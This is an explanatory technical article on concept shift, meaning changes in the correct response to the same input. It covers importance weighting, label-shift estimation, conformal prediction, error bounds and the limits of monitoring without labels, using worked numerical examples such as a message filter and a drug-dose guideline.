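# Concept shift in deployed AI systems: when the correct response to an input changes

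## What do methods for shifted data assume?

Concept shift is a change in the correct response to the same input. The term comes from machine learning, where it is one of several ways the data a system receives in use can differ from the data its developers tested it on.

Most claims about how well an AI system works begin as measurements on test data. A developer collects inputs, records the correct response to each, counts the system's mistakes, and then makes a claim about cases that nobody has checked. Elementary statistics supports that step when the later cases come from the same source as the test cases. Often they don't. Users may ask about different topics than the testers did, or a rare kind of case may become common. Statisticians have developed methods that correct for such differences, some with mathematical guarantees, but all of these methods assume that something stays the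 same between testing and use.

### Two ways to split one distribution

Write X for the input that a system receives and Y for the correct response, meaning the response that counts as right at the time of use. Let p stand for probabilities in the test data and q for probabilities in use. (Papers in this field often say "training data" for the cases with known answers and "test data" for the cases that come later, so anyone who goes to the originals has to translate.) The probability of meeting input x together with correct response y splits in two ways:

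```
p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)
```

Suppose a filter sorts messages into harmful and harmless. In the first split, p(x) is how often a given message turns up, and p(y|x) is the probability that this message is harmful. In the second, p(y) is the share of all messages that are harmful, and p(x|y) is how often a given message turns up among the harmful ones. Both splits always hold, for q as well as p. A method makes an assumption only when it treats one of the factors as the same in p and q.

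Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct response to each input does not. In symbols, q(x) differs from p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). (Statisticians call an input variable a "covariate.") Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit the formulation to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. For example, a tutoring system might be tested mostly on algebra and then used mostly for geometry, while the correct answer to each geometry problem stays the same.

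Under label shift, the proportions of the correct responses change but the distribution of inputs for each response does not, so q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). A wave of spam is an example if the new spam looks like the old spam.

Concept shift violates both assumptions. For some inputs q(y|x) differs from p(y|x), and for some responses q(x|y) differs from p(x|y). Suppose a platform permits a certain phrase in spring and bans it in autumn. Messages containing the phrase move from the harmless class to the harmful one, which changes both the probability of "harmful" given such a message and the mix of messages in the harmful class. When the change happens over time, writers often call it concept drift.

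Covariate shift methods assume that p(y|x) stays the same between the training data and the new data, and label shift methods assume that p(x|y) does. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when nobody has labelled the new cases, because unlabelled messages show which inputs now arrive but not the correct responses to them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) write in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes, "the task is impossible".

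### Importance weighting

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 questions, 800 easy and 200 hard. It gets 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 10%. In use, half of the questions are hard. The developer can correct the estimate without marking any new answers by weighting each easy test question by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This gives an error rate of 17.5%, which is correct for the new mix if the error rate within each kind of question stays the same.

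The factor q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight. Kimura and Hino set out line by line why it works. Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss, a number that measures how bad the system's output on x is when the correct response is y, and E for an average:

```
E_p[ (q(X)/p(X)) ℓ(X,Y) ] = Σ (q(x)/p(x)) ℓ(x,y) p(x) p(y|x)
                          = Σ ℓ(x,y) q(x) p(y|x)
                          = Σ ℓ(x,y) q(x) q(y|x)
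                          = E_q[ ℓ(X,Y) ]
```

The step from the first line to the second cancels p(x), which requires only that every input that can occur in use had some chance of occurring in the test. The third line replaces p(y|x) with q(y|x), and the entire covariate shift premise is that these two are equal. Developers can also use the same weights to train a model. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), Shimodaira proved that a model fitted by weighted likelihood converges on the one with the lowest expected loss under the new mix of inputs.

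In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights. A common way is to pool the test inputs with a sample of live inputs, train a classifier to tell the two apart, and compute each weight from the classifier's odds. An input that the classifier judges to be live with probability 0.8 gets a weight proportional to 0.8/0.2. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires live inputs but no correct responses.

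When some weights are large, a few examples dominate the result. A standard rule of thumb for measuring this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 1,000 questions above it is 640, so the corrected estimate is about as noisy as one from 640 unweighted questions. The problem is much worse when inputs have many features. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) describes experiments in which weighting performed badly on the full set of features even with the true weights, which suggests that small effective samples caused most of the harm and errors in estimating the weights caused less. Kimura and Hino describe a softer version of weighting that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

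Text has many features, so anyone who applies the method to a language model will probably weight by a summary of the input, such as topic or difficulty. The premise then has to hold for that summary. If the hard questions in use are harder than the hard questions in the test, the 17.5% figure is wrong, even though the correct answer to every question has stayed the same.

All these difficulties concern the weights, which researchers have studied a good deal. The assumption that p(y|x) stays unchanged gets less attention. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani et al., 2026), which analyses what happens to performance on old data when a company replaces one model with another, still introduces it as the "standard" covariate shift assumption.

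### Recovering the share of each correct response

Lipton and colleagues open with a medical example. In August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a hospital trains a model to detect it from chest X-rays. In January the same model classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. Since the model is unchanged, the patients must have changed. During an outbreak more people have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did before. This is label shift, and the task is to estimate the new prevalence q(y), or equivalently the weight q(y)/p(y) for each diagnosis.

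Their method, black box shift estimation, needs only the classifier's outputs. On the labelled data, count how often the classifier gives each output for each true class; the resulting table is its confusion matrix. On the live data, count how often it gives each output, with no labels at all. If the members of each class look the same as before, the classifier treats them the same as before, and so the two counts must satisfy

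```
q(output) = Σ p(output | y) q(y)        (sum over the classes y)
```

which is a set of linear equations in the unknown shares q(y).

Take the message filter again. In testing it flags 90% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. In use it flags 26% of all traffic. If h is the harmful share of that traffic, then

```
0.9 h + 0.1 (1 − h) = 0.26
              0.8 h = 0.16
                  h = 0.20
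```

One message in five is harmful, so using the 26% flag rate as the harm rate would have overestimated it. If the test set was half harmful, the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for harmful examples and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for harmless ones. The developer can use these weights to re-estimate the filter's error rate or to retrain the filter.

Besides its premise, the method requires that every class that occurs in use also occurred in the labelled data, and that the classifier respond differently to different classes. A filter that flagged half of the harmful and half of the harmless messages would flag half of all messages whatever h was, so its flag rate could not be used to estimate h. A filter that distinguishes the classes only weakly magnifies errors in the measured flag rate. An error of one percentage point moves the estimate of h by 1.25 points with the 90/10 filter, but by ten points with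 a filter that flags 60% of harmful and 50% of harmless messages. The general error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove grows in a similar way, because it divides by the square of a number that falls to zero as two classes become indistinguishable to the classifier.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on a standard collection of handwritten digits and another of small photographs. On the digits, it recovered the weights more accurately than the best earlier technique, which could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. They simulated the shift by resampling images class by class, which keeps p(x|y) fixed by construction. The experiments are good evidence that the estimator works when p(x|y) stays fixed, but they do not show how often that condition holds outside the laboratory.

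### Two methods, two different things held fixed

People often define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X), but this is too loose because P(Y|X) can change while the concept stays the same. In the filter's test set, half the messages were harmful, and 90% of flagged messages were harmful. In live traffic, where one message in five is harmful, harmful flagged messages make up 18% of all messages and harmless flagged ones 8%, so only 69% of flagged messages are harmful. The probability that a flagged message is harmful has dropped by 21 points, although neither the filter nor the definition of harm has changed.

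So label shift does move P(Y|X), but in a way that anyone with the weights can compute. By Bayes' rule,

```
q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(y′) p(y′|x),    where w(y) = q(y)/p(y)
```

and for a flagged message this gives 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 1.6 × 0.1) = 0.69. Two numbers, one for each class, account for the change at every input. Concept shift comes with no such formula. The probability can rise for one message and fall for the next, and no count of flags determines which.

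Corrections for covariate shift and label shift can give conflicting answers from the same data. Suppose an analyst sees only the flags and assumes covariate shift, so that flagged messages are still harmful 90% of the time and unflagged ones 10% of the time. The analyst would estimate that 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1, or about 31%, of live traffic is harmful. The estimate under label shift was 20%. Both calculations use the same test set and the same 26% flag rate, and the flag counts are not evidence for one assumption over the other.

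The choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Lipton and colleagues cite a rule from Schölkopf and co-authors (2012) that covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the response, and label shift suits problems where the response causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. A language model's tasks seem to include both kinds. In arithmetic, the problem determines the answer, but in filtering harmful messages, the sender's harmful purpose comes before the message.

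### Conformal prediction

Importance weighting corrects an average. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives a statement about the next case. Instead of one answer it returns a set of answers, built so that the set contains the correct one with a probability chosen in advance, say 90%. That probability is the coverage. The cheapest version, split conformal prediction, works with any finished model:

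1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in building the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. Choose a score that is high when a response fits an input badly. For a classifier, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, use one minus the probability that the model gives to that response.
3. Compute the score of the correct response in every calibration case and sort the scores. For coverage 1 − α, take as threshold the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that position exceeds n, the threshold is infinite and the set contains everything.
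4. For a new input, return every response that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. It holds for any data distribution and even for a poor model, although a poor model produces larger prediction sets.

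Coverage is an average over all cases, so it can hide a bad result in a small group. Li and colleagues, who studied the triage of lung cancer patients, show that if a share π of cases belongs to the class that matters, overall coverage of 1 − α guarantees coverage of only 1 − α/π within that class. If 20% of messages are harmful and the target is 90%, the guaranteed coverage for harmful messages is only 50%, so the prediction sets could leave out the label "harmful" for half of them and still meet the target. This problem remains even when the conditional is fixed, and it matters for any safety claim that quotes a single coverage figure.

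Covariate shift breaks the symmetry, because the new input no longer comes from the same source as the calibration inputs. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired it with importance weights. In the ordinary method each calibration score counts equally when one looks for the threshold. In the weighted method, calibration case i counts in proportion to its weight w(Xᵢ) = q(Xᵢ)/p(Xᵢ), and the new input x contributes its own weight w(x), placed at infinity:

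```
share of case i        =  w(Xᵢ) / ( w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) )
share placed at ∞      =  w(x)  / ( w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) )
```

The threshold is the score below which 1 − α of this weighted total lies. If a new input is of a kind that was rare in calibration, w(x) is large, much of the total is at infinity, and the set becomes very wide. With the true weights, the guarantee is again exactly 1 − α for any number of calibration cases, provided p(y|x) is the same for the calibration data and the new inputs.

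Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 NASA measurements of aerofoil noise, each with five input variables. They aimed for 90% coverage and averaged their results over 5,000 random splits of the data.

| Setting | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shifted inputs, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shifted inputs, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted inputs, estimated weights | 91.0% |

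With the weights, coverage varied more from split to split than it had without any shift, because weighting reduced the effective sample size. The recovery is impressive, but each input had only five variables, very few compared with a page of text. The researchers produced the shift by resampling the measurements in favour of certain inputs, so every aerofoil kept the noise level that NASA had recorded for it, and the method's assumption held by design, as it had in the image experiments.

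### Correct responses in free text

A filter chooses between two labels, and a sum has one answer. A request for a condolence letter has no single correct response, since thousands of letters would do and many others would not. For a system that writes free text, the place of Y therefore goes to an acceptability function, a rule that says whether a given response to a given input is acceptable at a given time. Write A_t(x, r) = 1 if response r to input x is acceptable at time t, and 0 if it is not. (Where competent judges disagree, A_t can be the fraction who accept.) If m(r|x) is the probability that the model writes r when it receives x, then its error rate at time t is

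```
Σ q(x) Σ m(r|x) [ 1 − A_t(x, r) ]
```

with the outer sum over inputs and the inner one over responses. Each of the three factors can change by itself. A change in q(x) is covariate shift, and importance weights can correct for it. A change in m is a change in the model, for instance when a provider silently updates it; that may raise or lower the error rate, but it does not alter what counts as right, and so it is not concept shift. A change in A_t is concept shift. The fixed-conditional premise, for free text, is the assumption that A_t is the same function when people use the system as it was when they tested it.

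Nobody has A_t written down, so test designers approximate it with reference answers, grading instructions, or a second model's verdict. Each of these reflects what somebody considered acceptable when it was written. The other methods carry over with adjustments. Coverage has to mean something like "the set contains at least one acceptable response". Label shift methods need a short list of classes, so they suit the classifiers around a language model, such as input filters, better than the text the model writes.

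### Concepts that drift

Researchers studied this problem before any of these corrections existed. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond incremental processing*, pointed out that for months after a volcanic eruption the usual signs of rain may predict badly while formerly useless signs predict well. They built a learning program that tried to distinguish such changes from noise. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, worked on programs that keep a window of recent examples and bring back old rules when old circumstances return. An earlier report by Widmer and Kubat under the same title attributes the drift to a "hidden context", a circumstance that determines the answer but is missing from the data. Its example is "mild weather", which means different things in Siberia and Central Africa.

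Concept shift in today's AI systems has four main causes, and in each case the input can be identical to one the developers tested. Facts go out of date, so the right answer to "who holds this office?" changes on the day of a handover. Legislatures, companies and societies change their laws, policies and norms, so a reply that complied last year may break a rule this year. Adversaries can give an innocent input a new meaning, for example by agreeing on a code word. Finally, the system's own actions can change the world in which people then judge it, as when a navigation service sends so many drivers down a quiet road that it becomes busy. Researchers call prediction in this last case performative prediction.

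## What happens to a guarantee when the correct answer changes?

The derivation of importance weighting replaces p(y|x) with q(y|x), which is valid only if the two are equal. Under concept shift they differ, but the method still returns an estimate, with no sign that it may be wrong. The possible error depends on how much the correct responses have changed.

### How much error a change can add

Suppose that the weights are exact and that the loss lies between 0 and 1, as it does when a mistake counts 1 and a correct response 0. With enough test data, the weighted estimate settles on the promised error below, while users experience the actual error:

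```
promised error = Σ q(x) Σ p(y|x) ℓ(x,y)
actual error   = Σ q(x) Σ q(y|x) ℓ(x,y)

actual − promised = Σ q(x) Σ [ q(y|x) − p(y|x) ] ℓ(x,y)
```

At any one input, some responses have become more likely to be the correct one and others less likely. The inner sum is largest when the loss is 1 on every response that gained probability and 0 on every response that lost some. It then equals the total probability gained, which is the total variation distance between the old and the new P(Y|X) at that input, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Call it TV(x). Then

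```
actual error ≤ promised error + Σ q(x) TV(x)
```

If every input has exactly one correct response, TV(x) is 1 where that response has changed and 0 elsewhere, so the added term is the share of live traffic whose correct response has changed. TV(x) can also be a fraction when people disagree about the correct response. For example, if 30% of judges used to call a joke harmful and 50% do now, TV(x) for that joke is 0.2. For a system that writes free text, the error rises by at most the probability that the system answers a live request with a response that used to be acceptable and no longer is.

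The average is taken over live inputs, and a change often leads people to ask more about whatever changed. A shop's new refund policy might affect 1% of the questions in the test set but 10% of the questions customers ask in the week after the announcement. The bound uses the 10% figure.

The bound is a worst case, because the error rises by the full amount only if the system was right on every affected input and keeps giving the old answer. Where the system was already wrong, the change may make its answer correct, so the actual error can also fall below the guaranteed one. The proportional increase can be largest for highly reliable systems. If 1% of the correct answers change, a guaranteed error of 10% rises to at most 11%, but a guaranteed error of 0.1% can rise to 1.1%, which is eleven times as high.

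The same bound applies to conformal prediction if the loss is 1 whenever the prediction set leaves out the correct answer. Suppose a message filter uses the weighted version, which guarantees 95% coverage, and a new policy then reverses the correct label on 8% of live traffic. The sets missed the correct label at most 5% of the time before the change and may now miss it up to 13% of the time, so only 87% coverage is still guaranteed.

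In that worst case, coverage is zero on the affected 8%, because every set there contains only the old label, and still 87/92, or about 94.6%, on the other 92%. Sets containing both labels would still include the correct answer after the reversal, so a less confident model loses less coverage than a more confident one. The 87% figure depends on the example's assumption that 8% of answers changed. A developer who could put an upper limit on that share would still have a guarantee, though a weaker one.

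### The joint-error term

Importance weighting is one way to get from test error to live error. Another is to bound the live error directly, without assuming that the labelling rule stays fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved two bounds of this kind for classifiers with two labels. Write f_p(x) for the probability that the right label for x is "yes" in the test data, and f_q(x) for the same probability in use. Their first bound is

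```
live error ≤ test error + d(p, q) + min( E_p|f_p − f_q| , E_q|f_p − f_q| )
```

where d(p, q) is twice the total variation distance between the two mixes of inputs. With two labels, |f_p(x) − f_q(x)| is exactly TV(x). If the mix of inputs has not changed, d(p, q) is zero and the bound becomes the one derived above. Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference in labelling to be "small in practice" and put their effort into d(p, q), which nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples when the distributions are arbitrary.

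Their second bound solves that estimation problem:

```
live error ≤ test error + ½ D(p, q) + λ
```

(A further term, omitted here, shrinks as the samples of inputs grow.) D compares the two mixes of inputs only as far as classifiers of the kind in use can tell them apart. A developer can approximate D with the same kind of test-or-live classifier that supplies importance weights. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of test error and live error that any classifier of the kind in use can achieve. The classifier that achieves it is h*.

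The proof for a classifier h is short:

1. The live error of h is at most the live error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on live inputs.
2. That rate differs from the rate at which they disagree on test inputs by at most ½ D. No correct responses enter into this step, since it compares two classifiers with each other.
3. The rate at which h and h* disagree on test inputs is at most the test error of h plus the test error of h*.

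Adding these up gives the test error of h, ½ D, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

Concept shift sets a lower bound on λ. Suppose the mix of inputs stays the same but the correct label flips on 8% of them. Any classifier that gives one answer per input is wrong on each flipped input either before or after the change, so λ is at least 8%, however large or sophisticated the model. Whenever the mix of inputs is unchanged, λ is at least the average of TV(x), because |h − f_p| + |h − f_q| is at least |f_p − f_q|. Ben-David and colleagues note that when λ is large, no classifier performs well in both settings, so training on the old data alone can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the new data.

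A developer can estimate every term in the second bound from labelled test data and unlabelled live inputs, except λ, which includes an error rate on live cases. So the bound gives a figure only if the developer assumes that λ is small. This assumption is weaker than a fixed P(Y|X), but of the same kind. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of adapting a spam filter from one group of users to a new user, which they say should help if users generally agree on what spam is.

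Later theorists have tried to replace λ with an explicit measure of how much the labelling has changed. A 2019 bound by Zhao and co-authors does this with a term that is again an average of |f_p − f_q|. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this term has no definite value when live inputs fall outside the range of the test data. For example, if no test question concerned a product released last month, there is no old answer to compare with the new one, so the average can take any value.

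Their fix pairs live inputs with nearby test inputs and compares the answers within each pair. A developer can estimate the resulting measure, but only with labelled examples from both the live and test data. The measure also has a drawback for language, because two neighbouring questions can have different correct answers even when nothing has changed, and it counts that difference too.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the change

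A developer usually has labelled test data and many unlabelled live inputs. If the correct responses change but the distribution of inputs does not, no statistic of the live inputs can reveal the change, because the inputs would have the same distribution if the correct responses had stayed the same.

1. In world A, the correct response to every live input follows the old rule. In world B, a new policy has reversed it on 8% of live traffic.
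2. The labelled test data come from the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the live inputs.
3. A monitoring method takes in the test data, the live inputs, the model's outputs and perhaps some random numbers. The model computes its outputs from the inputs, so they too have the same distribution in both worlds.
4. Everything that goes into the method therefore has the same distribution in A as in B, and so does whatever comes out of it.

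Suppose worlds A and B have the same inputs but different correct answers. A monitor that sees only unlabelled inputs and raises a false alarm 5% of the time in A will also raise an alarm only 5% of the time in B, where the alarm would be justified. Estimates of the error rate have the same limitation. If the error rate is 5% in A and 13% in B, the best compromise is an estimate of 9%, which is four percentage points off in both worlds. Any other estimate is further off in one of them, and collecting more unlabelled inputs does not help.

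The argument does not depend on how the method works. It applies to confidence scores, to disagreement among several models, and to a second language model that grades the first one's responses, as long as the grader's knowledge predates the change. It does not apply to a grader that can read the new policy, because that grader's verdicts amount to new labels. It also does not apply to complaints and appeals from users, since these carry information about the correct response.

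*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states that any statistic computed from X alone keeps the same distribution as long as X does. It also cites a benchmark by Lukats and co-authors (2024), in which label-free drift detectors could not find changes in P(Y|X) unless the inputs also shifted. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites impossibility results from two groups writing in 2022 and also concludes that detecting a pure concept shift requires new labelled data.

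In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran into the limit while monitoring a prior-fitted network (PFN), a model that reads a set of labelled table rows as its prompt and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Their monitor retrains the last part of the network for a few steps to contradict its own predictions on a batch of live rows while staying correct on a set of old labelled rows. These two aims conflict on familiar inputs but hardly interfere with each other on unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliar inputs leave the loss on the old rows unusually low. A low enough loss sets off the alarm.

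Nguyen and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen level plus 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration runs on familiar data. With a 5% level and 99 runs, the bound is 6%. They count an alarm as false if the inputs come from the same distribution as before, which is also true under a pure concept shift. The chance of detecting a pure concept shift is therefore below 6% too. Their experiments agree with this. When P(Y|X) changed and the input distribution did not, accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 points, but on nine of ten datasets the monitor raised alarms no more often than at baseline.

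### What input monitoring does detect

Monitoring the inputs is still worthwhile because many failures begin there. Its most direct use is to detect changes in the mix of inputs, some of which matter more than others. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes tests that give extra weight to drift towards the kinds of input on which the model did badly in testing. This works if P(Y|X) is fixed, since otherwise those test results may be out of date. If P(X|Y) is fixed instead, a monitor can use the black box method of Lipton and colleagues.

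A monitor can also confuse a harmless change in the inputs with a damaging one. Nguyen and colleagues designed theirs to respond to a shift's harm rather than its size. Across 14 datasets, it matched or beat 15 existing detectors on harmful shifts and gave the best trade-off of any method on harmless ones. However, their proof that it works covers only extreme shifts. By their estimates, the theorem's condition held on none of ten benchmarks at realistic severity, so the evidence for the monitor at those severities is experimental.

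Concept shift often does leave a trace in the inputs. After a change of government, people ask more questions about the new minister, and after a new rule they ask what it allows. An alarm that follows such a surge gives the developer a reason to look, but the alarm would be the same if people had merely become curious and every answer had stayed as it was. And a monitor misses the quiet cases, in which users go on asking what they always asked. (A silent update by the provider, which changes the model and not the correct response, is much easier to catch, because the developer can send a fixed list of inputs every day and compare the outputs.)

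### How many fresh labels it takes

To detect concept shift, a developer needs a sample of live cases whose correct responses someone has judged by the current standard. The smaller the fall in accuracy the developer wants to detect, the larger the sample must be.

Take a system with a known accuracy of 95%, and suppose that the developer wants to notice a fall to 93%. The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and to ask for an 80% chance of catching a real fall of that size. In a normal distribution, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average and 20% lie more than 0.842 below it. The number of labels is then

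```
n = ( 1.645 √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 √(0.93 × 0.07) )² / (0.95 − 0.93)²
  = ( 0.3585 + 0.2148 )² / 0.0004
  ≈ 820
```

In a sample of 820, the developer expects 41 mistakes if accuracy is still 95% and about 57 if it has fallen to 93%, and raises the alarm at 52 or more. The number of labels needed to detect a drop is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size. Detecting a one-point drop, to 94%, takes about 3,100 labels, and detecting a drop to 87% takes about 65.

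For a company with millions of users, 820 labels is a modest expense, at least where a correct response is easy to judge. But that covers only one check, and a developer who repeats it every week will get a false alarm about once in 20 weeks even if nothing changes. The calculation also treats the 95% as exactly known. If it is estimated from a test set of the same size as the live sample, both samples need about 1,740 cases.

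A random sample is also an inefficient way to find a change that affects one topic. Suppose the whole two-point fall comes from a topic that makes up a little over 2% of traffic, where nearly every answer has become wrong. The 820 random cases include fewer than 20 from that topic, and the other 800 mostly add noise. If the evaluator had known which topic to sample, five labelled cases from it would have been enough to detect the change, since a system that is 95% accurate makes two or more mistakes in five only about 2% of the time.

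### How often P(Y|X) changes in measured data

How much this matters depends on how often P(Y|X) changes. The best evidence comes from tabular data about people and traffic, where researchers have the correct responses from more than one place or year. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used five such datasets, three from the US census and two from traffic records. They trained models in one place, tested them in another, and estimated how much of the lost accuracy came from a change in P(Y|X) and how much from a change in the mix of inputs.

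To split the loss, they weighted both datasets towards the inputs that are common in both. On that shared set of inputs they measured how much the model's loss differs between the old labels and the new ones, which gives the part due to P(Y|X). The remainder comes from the inputs. Among the pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points (they put the number at 169), 87.2% owed more than half of the fall to P(Y|X). The introduction to the same paper gives 80%, without explaining the difference. The seven pairs that they examined most closely were these:

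| Task and move | Fall in accuracy (points) | Part due to P(Y\|X) | R² between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
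| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column concerns a comparison developers often make, between one model and another. Liu and colleagues trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each and measured how well accuracy in the old place predicted accuracy in the new one, with an R² of 1 meaning perfect prediction. The prediction was good when the accuracy loss came mostly from changes in the inputs, but much worse when it came mostly from changes in P(Y|X), and in those cases the ranking of the models also varied from case to case. So concept shift can undermine the claim that one model is better than another, as well as the claim that either is 95% accurate.

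They also tried a way to choose which inputs to label. They fitted one model to the old labels and one to the new, then looked for the kinds of input on which the two disagreed most. For California and Puerto Rico, these were mainly college graduates in business and educational jobs. Adding 250 labelled cases from that group to the training data improved five standard models more than adding 250 random cases from Puerto Rico did. Finding the group takes some labels from the new place, so the method reduces the amount of labelling needed but doesn't eliminate it.

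Later work has reached similar conclusions. In a 2025 revision, Liu and colleagues widened the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind of shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared a prior-fitted network with XGBoost, a standard method built from decision trees, on nine datasets. Both were less accurate on the datasets with concept shift than on those with covariate shift. This is weaker evidence because the two groups contain different datasets, and some of the tasks may simply be harder. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 shifts from one place to another in three census datasets and warns that data from the old place may reveal little about the new one.

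The 87.2% is a share of the pairs in which accuracy fell a great deal, so it is not the chance that P(Y|X) changes in a given deployment. Nearly all the pairs compare two places, whereas a deployed system mostly has to cope with change over time. The one natural change over time in the table, seven years of insurance data from New York, came mostly from the inputs.

There is even less evidence for text. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tested a classifier of toxic comments for accuracy drops of more than 5 points in any subgroup containing at least 5% of the comments. It found clear evidence that a change in the mix of comments caused such a drop (p = 0.00), but no evidence that a change in which comments count as toxic did (p = 0.83). The affected subgroup contained more discussion of politics, race and identity. This is one dataset, and a high p-value does not prove that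 nothing changed. A dataset that raters labelled under a single set of instructions also could not show a change in the standard for toxicity.

Liu and colleagues would have expected that result. They conjecture that P(Y|X) changes so often in tabular data because tables leave out things that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions, while the text in language tasks usually contains most of what determines the answer. Their claim about language is plausible for toxicity or sentiment, but less so for a question about who holds an office, because people who ask it rarely include the date.

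## Has the answer changed, or was part of the question left out?

The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes when a new prime minister takes office because the question leaves out the date. Adding one, as in "Who was the prime minister on 1 March 2020?", fixes the answer. A defender of the fixed-conditional premise can generalise from this example by arguing that the correct response depends on both the input X and a context C, such as the date, the place or the policy in force, and that P(Y|X,C) stays the same. On this view, concept shift is covariate shift in an unrecorded variable.

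### One question under two guidelines

In a hypothetical example, an old guideline sets a drug's maximum daily dose for adults at 4 grams, and a new one sets it at 3 grams. Clinics switch at different times, and their staff all ask an assistant the same question, "What is the maximum daily dose?" Clinics on the old guideline ask 80% of the questions in the test data but only 10% in deployment.

Write c for the guideline. If the correct answer under each guideline is fixed, then

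```
p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,c) p(c|x)        (sum over the guidelines c)
q(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,c) q(c|x)

q(y|x) − p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,c) [ q(c|x) − p(c|x) ]
```

The probability that "4 grams" is correct falls from 80% to 10%, and in the formula the whole fall comes from the change in p(c|x). The formula also implies that, at any input, the total variation distance between the old and new P(Y|X) is at most the distance between the old and new P(C|X), which is 0.7 here. A developer who logs the guideline with each question can therefore calculate an upper bound on the change in correct answers without judging any new answers.

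Importance weighting also works again if the weights cover both the question and the guideline. If the assistant always answers "4 grams", its test error is 20%. Weights based on the question alone leave this at 20%, because the question is always the same. When the weights include the guideline, test cases from the old guideline get a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and those from the new one get 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The corrected error is 0.2 × 4.5 = 90%, which matches the true error in deployment.

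The idea is about thirty years old. Widmer and Kubat describe a program that learned to share work among the computers in a cluster. Its only input was the length of the queue at each computer. Whether a given queue meant that a computer was overloaded depended on the kind of work in it, such as how much disk access or memory it needed, and the program had no data on that. The same queue lengths could therefore call for different decisions on different days.

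More recent work puts the argument in causal terms. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting from a household's attributes whether it receives food stamps, when each US state has its own eligibility rules. If a hidden variable U influences both X and Y, a change in how often each value of U occurs can produce covariate shift, label shift and concept shift at once, even though P(X,Y|U) is the same everywhere. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result and illustrates it with a treatment that doctors give mostly to the severely ill. If patients become sicker on average, the link between treatment and recovery changes, although the treatment works as before.

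In at least one narrow case, adding the omitted variable provably restores the covariate shift assumption. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) covers records in which values are missing at different rates in two places. A model trained in one place may then fail in the other. The paper includes a proof that P(Y|X) is the same in both places once the input also indicates which values are missing, provided that values go missing independently of the other variables or depending only on variables that are always recorded.

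### Contexts that no test case covers

Now suppose the new guideline came out after the test. Every test case has the old guideline, so p(c) for the new one is zero and its weight, 0.9/0, is undefined. Importance weighting no longer applies, but the calculation can still return a number. Developers often divide a weighted estimate by the sum of the weights. Only old-guideline cases contribute, so the assistant that always answers "4 grams" gets an estimated error of 0%, although its actual error is 90%.

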